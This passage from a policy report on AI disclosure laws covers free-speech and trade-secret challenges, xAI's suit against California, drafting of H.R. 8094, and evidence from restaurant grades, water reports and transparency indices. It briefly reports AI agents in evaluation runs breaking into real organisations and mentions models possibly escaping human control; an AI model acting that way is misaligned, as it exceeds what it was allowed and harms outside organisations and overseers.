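Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. About 30,000 agents run inside Anthropic, so each of METR's six people would have about 5,000 to watch.

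A small team can still estimate how common a behaviour is if it picks its own sample. As with the refusal tests, finding no violations in 300 random transcripts (50 for each of the six) would suggest a violation rate of at most about 1%.

Random samples are likely to miss rare incidents. *Who Can Say No?* reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and eventually found four break-ins at real organisations. A random sample of 300 would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of four given transcripts. Evaluators therefore need automated searches, which they can test by planting violations and checking whether the search finds them. This takes fewer people than reading every transcript, but they must be skilled enough to notice when the search is unreliable.

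There are few such people. METR has now been inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the checks on two leading developers. Larger budgets would help the government institutes and new auditing firms train staff, though both would have to compete with the developers' salaries. A law could also start by requiring audits of a few important claims and expand as more auditors qualify. Illinois's first required audits come about a year after its law takes effect.

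## Free speech and trade-secret limits on compelled disclosure

Developers can challenge disclosure laws under the First and Fifth Amendments. The First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent as well as to speak, and companies share much of that protection. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a trade secret can be property. xAI has used both arguments against AB 2013, California's training-data law, and companies would probably use them against H.R. 8094 too.

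Free-speech and trade-secret objections tend to apply to different disclosures. The government can more easily require a list of data sources because it is plainly factual, but the list may be a valuable secret. A developer's opinion of what might go wrong with its model is much harder to compel, though it is worth little to a competitor.

### How strictly a court reviews the duty

When a law forces someone to deliver a message, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would do, and most laws fail this test. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

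*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set an easier test for required disclosures. Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the duty is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

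In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Court refused to apply that test to a California law on pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion. The law required licensed centres to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The majority reasoned that the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and that abortion was a controversial subject. It concluded that the notice would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, because California could have advertised its services itself. But it said it was not questioning the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings, or of factual disclosures about commercial products.

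A developer would therefore argue first that its disclosure is not commercial speech, which would normally bring strict scrutiny. If that failed, it would argue that the content is controversial or a matter of opinion, which would rule out *Zauderer*.

### Meat labels, conflict minerals and content moderation

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., has decided two cases that point in different directions. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), it upheld a rule that meat labels must show where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered, although nobody claimed that the old labels were deceptive. The full court held that *Zauderer* also covers disclosures that serve interests other than preventing deception, such as letting shoppers choose by country of origin.

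A year later, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a divided panel of the same court struck down part of a rule on minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the mineral trade helped fund a war. The rule required companies that could not rule out such minerals to state, in a securities filing and on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The panel limited *Zauderer* to advertising and point-of-sale labels. It also found no good evidence that the statement would reduce the fighting, and thought the statement made companies accept moral blame for the war.

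If a developer sued the FTC in Washington, it could argue that the minerals case rules out the lenient test, because a disclosure page under H.R. 8094 would be neither an advertisement nor a label. But the bill would let a developer describe its model in its own words, and most of the required facts do not imply that the developer did anything wrong.

The most awkward precedent for AI disclosure laws is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A state law required social media companies to report whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. The court held that a platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but that these reports would reveal its opinions on highly controversial subjects. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and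 found that the reporting duty would probably fail that test. California dropped those parts of the law in a 2025 settlement.

### Drug prices and greenhouse gases

The Ninth Circuit has since been more accepting of laws that require factual reports. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), it upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report information about their prices. The court treated these reports as commercial speech because they give economic facts about particular products on the market.

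On 9 November 2026 the same court, with different results for different items, ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. This is the closest guide so far to how a court might divide up an AI disclosure form:

- **Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys.** The court held these to be factual commercial speech that probably survives intermediate scrutiny. It compared them to product warnings for investors and noted, as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), that no company had to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policies.
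- **Emissions by suppliers and customers.** These concern other people's conduct, so the court applied strict scrutiny. Companies would have to collect the data from others or estimate it from industry averages, and the judges thought neither method accurate enough to justify the duty.
- **Reports on climate-related financial risk.** These also probably fail. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy.

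The ruling may not last. It decided only which claims were likely to succeed, and petitions for rehearing were due by 23 November. Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked the emissions reports too. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he thought a disclosure does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful.

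Bennett's point is AI companies' best argument. Almost any statement by a large company, including its views on immigration, would be useful to somebody, so usefulness alone cannot limit what the government may compel a company to disclose. The majority responded by requiring the disclosure to be closely linked to the company's own operations and to transactions. Most facts about how a developer built a product and what it does with customers' data have that link.

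### xAI against California

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It claimed that the law takes its trade secrets, compels its speech and is too vague to follow. It also asked Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court in Los Angeles and Riverside, for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking enforcement against xAI while the case continued.

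Bernal refused in early March 2026. His order, with a related finding that xAI had standing to sue, is the only substantive ruling in the case that had appeared by the end of November. He found xAI unlikely to win on any of its three claims:

- **Speech.** Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model. Long extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he was tempted by *Zauderer* but chose intermediate scrutiny, since the Supreme Court has seldom used the easier test outside misleading advertising.
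- **Vagueness.** "High-level summary" is unclear by itself, he wrote, but a precise list of contents follows it. xAI complained that the law does not define "dataset", yet had used the word with ease throughout its own complaint.
- **Trade secrets.** He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's claim too abstract, according to Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

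California did not win outright, and Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its speech claim, because evidence might show that high-level summaries do little for consumers. The published statements could supply that evidence. It is hard to argue that OpenAI's one-page summary, for instance, directly helps anyone choose between models. A vague summary protects trade secrets and takes little effort to write, but it also weakens the state's reason for requiring it.

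xAI appealed. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, answers its main arguments. xAI says that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction. The brief replies that the Supreme Court wrote "usually defined" that way, and that drug companies must publish side effects they would rather not mention. xAI also relies on *X Corp.*, pointing out that AB 2013 makes developers explain how their data furthers a system's purpose and why they cleaned it.

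xAI has a better case on the second item than the brief suggests. The brief treats developers' reasons for cleaning data as uncontroversial. That is true of removing duplicate pages, but one developer might remove pages it considers racist, and another might remove pages it considers "woke". Each would have to explain a political judgment. California could avoid this by asking what a developer removed and how, without asking why.

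The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually goes to court to protect speech, also sided with California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should review laws less strictly when those laws help accurate information about commercial products circulate. On this view, free speech matters partly because listeners need information, and a company that withholds facts about its product deprives them of it. The argument is persuasive for data sources. Its limit to factual information about products matters because, without it, a government could use the same argument to demand a newspaper's reasons for choosing its stories.

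The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and mentioned the drug-price and climate rulings. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Even if xAI loses the appeal, it can return to Bernal with more evidence.

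### The items of H.R. 8094, from safe to risky

No court has ruled on H.R. 8094, and the FTC's regulations would settle much of the wording. The table gives a rough estimate of the risk for each item under the decisions above.

| Required item | Risk of a successful speech claim | Risk of exposing a trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| Version, release date, languages and the last date the training data covers | Very low | Very low |
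| Computing power used to train and run the model | Low | Moderate, since rivals could estimate the developer's efficiency and demand |
| What the developer collects and keeps from users | Low | Low |
| Sources of training data and how the developer collected it | Low | Low for categories, high for a full list |
| Results on public benchmarks | Low | Low |
| Size and make-up of the data, including demographics | Moderate | Moderate |
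| Efforts to follow the NIST framework, another approved standard or a model specification | Moderate | Low |
| Precautions on elections, health, weapons and other listed subjects | Moderate to high | Moderate, if the account explains how a filter works |
| "Foreseen limitations or risks" | High for predictions, low for measured faults | Low |

Compute resembles emissions from a company's own operations because the developer can take the number from its records and publish it without committing to an opinion. A list of data sources is also factual, even though other people wrote the data, because the developer chose and copied it.

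The demographic item is weaker because it could make developers guess the traits of people they don't know, much as companies would have had to estimate their suppliers' emissions from averages.

The list of sensitive subjects comes closest to *X Corp.*, because the government would choose topics such as elections and make companies explain how their models handle them. Tarnfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, would be taking a side in a political argument if it had to define "harmful information" about an election, but it would only be describing a product if it had to report just that its assistant Lark refuses to predict results and how often the refusal worked in tests. The duty to describe efforts to follow NIST's framework is safer, since a developer may choose another standard, but a company that rejects every such standard might object to explaining itself by the one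 the government prefers.

"Foreseen limitations or risks" covers both measured faults and contested predictions. If Tarnfield's tests show that Lark's weapons filter misses 12% of questions in Swahili, a duty to disclose that fault resembles the safety warnings that the Supreme Court did not question in *NIFLA*. A forecast of whether Lark's successors might escape human control is much closer to the climate-risk reports. Supporters could answer that those reports concerned a company's strategy, while H.R. 8094 concerns dangers to the people who use the product. That distinction may persuade some judges when the risks come from today's models, but it is harder to maintain for speculative risks.

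The state laws on frontier models are more vulnerable to free-speech and trade-secret challenges than H.R. 8094 is. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Sokhansanj (2026) warns in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that both laws would be called into question if courts accepted xAI's arguments. The safety frameworks that these laws also require are easier to defend because, like terms of service, they describe a company's own procedures.

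### Would a confidential filing be easier to defend?

A law that requires a company to disclose information only to a regulator still compels speech, so the First Amendment still applies. But confidentiality removes the strongest objection, that the government is forcing the company to deliver a message to the public under its own name. Governments have long collected information confidentially, for example through tax returns.

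xAI seems to accept that there is a difference. It argues that the Oregon case does not help California because drug companies there report to an agency, while AI developers must address the public. The brief for California replies that Oregon's agency then publishes the reports, apart from trade secrets.

A confidential filing cannot help a consumer choose a model, so the government would have to justify it on other grounds, such as detecting false statements or investigating accidents, and show that it needs the information for that purpose. California failed to show such a need in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), and the Supreme Court struck down its requirement that charities confidentially report the names of their major donors. The state had rarely used the lists to start investigations and had accidentally put many of them online. The case concerned freedom of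 association, and disclosing donors' names can expose them to threats in a way that disclosing a training log does not, but the ruling shows that a disclosure requirement can be unconstitutional even if the filings are confidential.

The FTC could more easily justify requiring confidential filings if it used them, for example by comparing a developer's internal test results with the developer's public page every year. It would also need secure systems, because a leak could destroy a trade secret as completely as publication could.

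### Trade secrets as property

Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. xAI's complaint describes its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI's claim that the law hands competitors "a roadmap". A ranked list of every source would do that, but it is hard to see how a statement as general as OpenAI's could. Both OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without suing.

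The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its health and safety data, some of which the agency could disclose or use when it judged competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that the data was property, and that the answer depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over:

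- Before October 1972, the law made no firm promise of secrecy, so disclosure was not a taking.
- From then until September 1978, it promised to protect data that a company had marked as a trade secret. Disclosing that data could be a taking.
- After September 1978, companies knew in advance how the EPA might use and disclose their data. If they applied anyway, they had accepted this in return for permission to sell.

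AB 2013 fits that last description badly because it covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California passed it. Sokhansanj thinks this could strengthen xAI's claim. H.R. 8094 would fit it better because its duties would begin about fifteen months after enactment, giving developers clear notice before they trained most of the models on the market by then. The strongest claims would concern older models still on sale.

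*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows that a court may strike down a disclosure law even when companies have notice that their trade secrets could be published. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and planned to publish the lists if doing so could reduce health risks. The federal appeals court in Boston struck the law down. The lead opinion reasoned that the companies had guarded their recipes for decades, that publication would destroy the recipes' value, and that the state offered nothing in return except permission to keep selling a lawful product. It also saw little evidence that smokers would benefit from full lists when the state could have published only the harmful ingredients.

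The disagreement over AI is about whether a frontier model is more like a pesticide or a cigarette brand. The Supreme Court described *Monsanto* as a case about permits for dangerous chemicals in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 case about raisins, and refused to treat permission to sell fruit as a special benefit. Developers would say that they need no permit to sell a chatbot. The government would reply that these products are new and possibly dangerous, as developers themselves warn. That is a strong argument for requiring developers to disclose safety tests, but a weak one for requiring them to disclose a list of cooking websites in Lark's training data.

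The government gets some further support from the Ninth Circuit, which also rejected a takings claim against Oregon's drug-price law. But Oregon protects some trade secrets from publication, and H.R. 8094 does not clearly do the same.

### When the redaction clause omits trade secrets

H.R. 8094 lets companies redact information for security or to comply with federal law. Neither ground helps a developer whose only concern is competition. Federal trade-secret law punishes people who steal a secret but does not forbid its owner to publish it. A contract that promises confidentiality to a publisher is not a federal law, so it does not justify redaction either.

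The gap matters less for information that a developer files with the FTC in confidence. The FTC Act already bars the agency from publishing trade secrets it obtains from companies, and the bill lists "sensitive" data among the information that need not be public. The FTC could therefore ask for a category summary on the website and a full list of domains in the confidential filing.

If the agency instead required the full list on the website, Tarnfield could ask a court to read the bill narrowly, since judges prefer interpretations that avoid constitutional problems. Tarnfield probably could not block publication just by calling it a taking. Under *Monsanto*, a company that can sue the federal government for compensation normally has to do so after the taking. Tarnfield would publish its list, lose the secret for good and then try to prove what it had been worth to win compensation from taxpayers.

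SB 53 avoids much of this by letting developers redact trade secrets, which Sokhansanj calls a safety valve. But a company can also use the trade-secret label to hide an embarrassing source. A better clause for H.R. 8094 would let a developer move a real trade secret from its public page to its FTC file, so that the regulator always sees the full version. The public page would note what kind of information had been moved. If the information was not secret, the FTC could reject the claim after giving the developer time to go to court.

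### Drafting a safer law

Congress or the FTC could lower the speech risk considerably by asking for records and measurements in place of opinions.

| Present wording asks for | Safer wording would ask for |
|---|---|
| Foreseen limitations or risks | Faults found in named tests, with the dates, conditions and failure rates |
| Precautions on listed subjects | Filters and refusal rules in use, which products have them, and their measured error rates |
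| Efforts to align with a standard | Whether the developer has adopted a standard, and which parts |
| Demographic make-up of the data | Demographic labels or estimates that the developer already holds |

Under this wording, a developer could avoid reporting faults by not looking for them. The law could address this by requiring certain tests before release. A duty to run a test regulates conduct rather than speech, and the test gives the company a factual result to report.

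Some of the most useful information would still be lost. METR found that Anthropic had recorded more doubt in its private risk report than in the public version. A company's private estimate of how close it is to a danger threshold is a judgment, so it would be among the hardest disclosures to compel. The estimate belongs in a confidential filing, where the government can defend requiring it as part of supervising dangerous models.

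Narrow coverage also helps, but Congress has to explain the boundaries. In *NIFLA*, the Court distrusted the second notice, required of unlicensed centres, partly because it applied to an oddly narrow group of speakers. H.R. 8094's user and compute thresholds are easy to connect to how many people a model affects or how powerful it is likely to be. The exemption for "fully open-source" models would be harder to justify if the FTC read it loosely enough to cover companies that publish only weights.

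H.R. 8094 lacks a statement of purpose and should have one. Congress could explain, for example, that buyers need to know whether an AI medical assistant was trained on current guidelines, and collect evidence that buyers use such information. The climate ruling shows why evidence matters. According to Morrison Foerster, the judges credited studies that found mandatory reporting had cut companies' emissions by about 7% to 8%, but rejected the state's claim to be preventing deception because the record did not support it.

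The government would also have a good argument against less restrictive alternatives to compelled disclosure. The judges suggested that California could estimate a supplier's emissions from public data, but usually only an AI developer has records of its data sources, training compute and handling of users' chats. The argument is weaker for safeguards, because government testers could measure some of them without the developer's help.

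Finally, Congress should state that if a court strikes down one required disclosure, the others remain in force. California's emissions law has such a clause, but a trial judge must still decide whether its valid duties can survive without the duty to report suppliers' emissions. Federal courts usually try to save the rest of a statute even without such a clause, but if an FTC regulation numbered each disclosure separately, a court could much more easily remove "foreseen risks" and keep the data summary.

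## What earlier disclosure laws and the first AI laws achieved

Judge Bernal refused to block AB 2013, but he warned that evidence might show its summaries do little for consumers. Researchers have gathered that kind of evidence on other disclosure laws for decades, and some think lawmakers should stop writing such laws.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The best-known critics of mandated disclosure are the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they surveyed research on loans, medical consent, consumer contracts and notices of constitutional rights, and concluded that disclosure mostly failed to inform people or improve their decisions, and sometimes hurt the people it was meant to help. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

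Their simplest point is that hardly anyone reads the documents. Yannis Bakos and colleagues (2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of them left before they could have read much of it. Few users of Lark, the messaging assistant made by the invented developer Tarnfield, would open a page about its training data either.

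Defenders of disclosure reply that most people never need to read it. A hospital purchasing team that rejects Lark after studying its disclosure page protects thousands of patients who never saw it. Journalists, competitors, investors and regulators can put similar pressure on a company. One reviewer in The Regulatory Review thought Ben-Shahar and Schneider had overreached by ignoring the many cases in which mandatory disclosure seems to work.

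This reply holds only if somebody understands the document and the company loses something when that person dislikes the contents.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade to display in the window, where diners can read it in a second. An inspector starts from 100 points and deducts points for each violation. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

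Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change. Scores rose, and revenue increased by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C, so diners were apparently using the cards. Admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California. For years this was the standard example of a disclosure law that made people safer.

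Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) then repeated the hospital analysis with more complete admissions data and a separate record of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so admissions had been unusually high and would have fallen anyway. They also found the same supposed benefit when they applied the original method to other southern counties that had not changed their grading.

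This reanalysis removes the best evidence that the grades prevented illness, but not the evidence that diners responded to them. The higher scores are harder to interpret because inspectors may become more lenient when a single point decides whether a restaurant gets an A. In an earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, Ho (2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and that a good score in New York City did little to predict how clean the restaurant would be later.

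A simple grade for AI models could fail in the same way. Buyers might use it, and developers might work to raise their grades, without the models becoming any safer.

### Water reports for customers who cannot switch

Federal law made water suppliers report their violations to customers every year. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied the effect of this requirement, using data on 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to each customer, cut their total violations by 30% to 44% as a result, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%, even though most households cannot change their water supplier.

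A likely explanation for this is that managers did not want to mail bad news to everyone in town, including voters and local officials. Customers could not have caused it by switching suppliers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument about consumer decisions does not cover this effect on the company as it prepares the report.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 resembles the AI bills more closely. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, post the results and notify applicants. The audit's main measure is an impact ratio. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. American employers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, although the law sets no minimum.

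Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for the audit reports and notices as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the students searched only a few months after the law took effect, so the rate may differ for other employers or at later dates.

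New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit of a hiring tool only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its own hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. When an employer has posted no audit report, outsiders cannot tell whether it broke the law or was exempt, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

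The published audits also look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market would fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios under 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

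Not posting an audit can cost a company less than posting one. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a posted audit could help the plaintiff in a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more.

The city did little to change that calculation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit by the New York State Comptroller, which covered the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had found one problem in 32 posted bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The staff also made test complaint calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the responsible agency. City officials had not consulted the city's technology office in their reviews. The agency has since agreed to most of the audit's recommendations,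 including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

Experts read the disclosures in New York, but there was very little to read, and the regulator missed most of the problems in what was disclosed.

### What the successful laws had

Disclosure at least got diners in Los Angeles to use the information and suppliers in Massachusetts to change their behaviour. Both regimes had a measure people could understand, a common format, outside checks on the figures and a penalty for not publishing them. The table compares them with New York's law and three AI disclosure regimes.

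| | Simple measure | Comparable format | Inspection | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles grades | One letter | Yes | County inspectors visit | Yes, where display is compulsory |
| Massachusetts water reports | Violations of legal limits | Yes | Suppliers test, regulators oversee | Yes |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Impact ratios | Partly; no central database | Auditors whom employers hire | Up to $1,500 a day, but employers can decide they are exempt |
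| California's AB 2013 | None | No | None | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | None | No; each developer writes its own framework | None routine | Up to $1 million per violation |
| H.R. 8094 | Benchmark results | Yes, through the FTC's database | None routine | Up to $53,088 a day |

Three cases cannot prove that these features are enough, or that a law needs all of them. But New York's experience shows why enforcing a penalty for failing to disclose depends on knowing who must disclose. H.R. 8094 has the same weakness, because its capability test is vague and developers do not publish their training compute. The FTC could largely fix this by publishing a list of the companies and models it considers covered, so that anyone could see which ones had filed nothing.

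### What AI developers disclose

The longest record of disclosure by AI companies is a scorecard that researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) aimed to show which developers were becoming more open and to push the others to follow. It scores each company on 100 items, with one point for each item adequately disclosed.

Of the current indicators, 34 cover how a developer builds its model, including data and computing, 30 cover the model's properties, risks and release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the developer handles the consequences. Two researchers score every item separately and settle their disagreements, and each company can then contest its score. In the 2025 edition, the two scorers agreed 89.4% of the time.

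| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, searches for six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked companies to submit reports, which the researchers published, so a company could earn points by disclosing new information. Companies did so on an average of more than 16 indicators each. This supports the claim that a single attentive reader can get companies to disclose more, even without a law.

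The lower scores in 2025 are not directly comparable with the earlier ones either, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine of the earlier indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and made several of the rest stricter. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest. Seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports, half as many as the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

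The third edition was still current in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results. The next table shows how many of the 13 companies disclosed each selected item.

| Item | Companies disclosing it |
|---|---|
| Terms of use; log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Tests of the model's capabilities | 12 |
| Security measures against theft of the model | 8 |
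| Risk tests, with results published at release | 4 |
| Tests of whether safeguards work | 3 |
| Computing used in the final training run | 2 |
| Main sources of licensed data | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

Companies disclose most when disclosure helps them sell the product or defend themselves in court. They therefore have more reason to publish capability scores, which can attract customers, than risk scores, which plaintiffs can use against them.

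The capability scores are also less useful because figures on the overlap between benchmark questions and training data are missing. A model may have memorised the answers to questions that were in its training data. H.R. 8094 would require benchmark results but does not mention overlap. The FTC could require developers to report the overlap with each score.

The index also offers some evidence on who reads disclosures. Four of the companies, IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, sell mainly to businesses, and their average score was more than double that of companies selling to both businesses and consumers. This group had the three highest scores, led by IBM's 95. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more disclosure because they take on the model's risks when they build products with it. That fits the view that expert readers matter more than the public. But the group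 has only four companies, and there could be other explanations. For example, IBM and Writer may have fewer secrets that competitors want.

Reading long disclosures has also become easier. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that sent no report. For five of the six, the agent missed fewer items than the human researchers did. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts had to check its work. Ben-Shahar and Schneider made their argument when few people had software that could read a long technical document for them. AI can now help people read such documents, but it cannot find a fact that the developer left out.

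Like the grades for European training-data summaries, these scores do not show whether a disclosure is true.

### SB 53's first year

Much of the first-year record of California's SB 53 is not public, but published safety frameworks are easy to find. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic posted a framework for complying with the law.

Counting the frameworks would exaggerate the law's effect, because several developers already had them. Before the law applied, seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed the level of risk they would consider unacceptable. The law should make more difference to a company such as xAI, which earned no point for this disclosure. A missing framework is as hard to interpret as a missing bias audit in New York, because outsiders often cannot tell whether the law covers a developer.

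In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first widely reported allegation of a breach. It accused OpenAI of violating its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability. According to the group, the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

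An outside group could make this accusation only because the framework was public, which is how disclosure is supposed to work. But OpenAI had written the standard, and the standard's ambiguity gave the company a defence. Only the attorney general can sue over such a breach, although The National Law Review notes that employees can sue over retaliation for reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation.

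The public can see even less about incidents, because developers report them confidentially. The state must publish anonymised summaries from January 2027, but a low total would be hard to interpret because the law defines incidents narrowly.

If California's November lawsuit against OpenAI includes a claim under SB 53, a judge may have to decide how closely a developer must follow its own framework. A settlement could leave that unresolved.

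Other readers can at least see when developers change their commitments. In July the Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C+ in its latest safety index, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The institute accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. It campaigns for stricter AI laws, so its grades warrant some caution. SB 53 would generally allow a developer to weaken its framework as long as it published and explained the change.

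### Does disclosure punish the developers that test most?

A developer that looks hard for problems will find more of them. If it must publish what it finds, it may look worse than a careless competitor and face more lawsuits. Similar concerns seem to have led New York employers to withhold the results of audits they had paid for. Wan and colleagues also think liability may discourage AI companies from reporting risks.

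The events of 2026 give this worry some support. Anthropic and OpenAI both found break-ins by searching their own records, and both then received long demands from the FTC. Those incidents had affected outside organisations, so an investigation was reasonable, but another developer could conclude that it is safer not to search its own records.

Part of the problem is that people compare raw counts. Suppose Tarnfield asks its filter 5,000 forbidden questions and 100 get through, while a competitor asks 50 and one gets through. Headlines might report 100 failures against one, although both filters failed 2% of the time. Tarnfield's result is also much more reliable because it ran more tests. By the method used earlier for refusal rates, Tarnfield can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 2.4%, while the competitor can be equally confident only that its rate is below about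 9%.

The FTC could therefore require developers to publish that upper limit beside the measured rate, and sort its database by the limit. Developers would then usually improve their position by testing more, if the filter worked. The calculation is valid only if the companies used comparable questions, so the FTC would have to specify a common test.

A compulsory test would also remove the advantage developers gain by not looking for problems. A restaurant in Los Angeles cannot keep its A grade by refusing to check its own kitchen, because the inspector comes anyway. Brundage and colleagues propose lower penalties for self-reported violations, which would help more with rare incidents, since no standard test would reliably produce them. Developers should also have to state how many runs they searched. Otherwise, a company that reported no incidents because it never searched for them would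 appear to be the safest.

### Disclosure without a standard

The other objection is that a disclosure law lets politicians claim to have acted while companies carry on as before. Writing in The Regulatory Review, a critic of Ben-Shahar and Schneider agrees that disclosure usually fails, but blames governments for using it as a "fig leaf" in place of real consumer protection.

The coalition letter that ARI and its allies sent to the Senate on 16 September 2026 makes a similar case about AI. Its signatories ranged from the progressive group Demand Progress Action to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wanted binding federal standards, with states keeping the power to go further. The letter's evidence comes from a summer of incidents under mostly voluntary disclosure, so it does not show that mandatory disclosure would have failed too.

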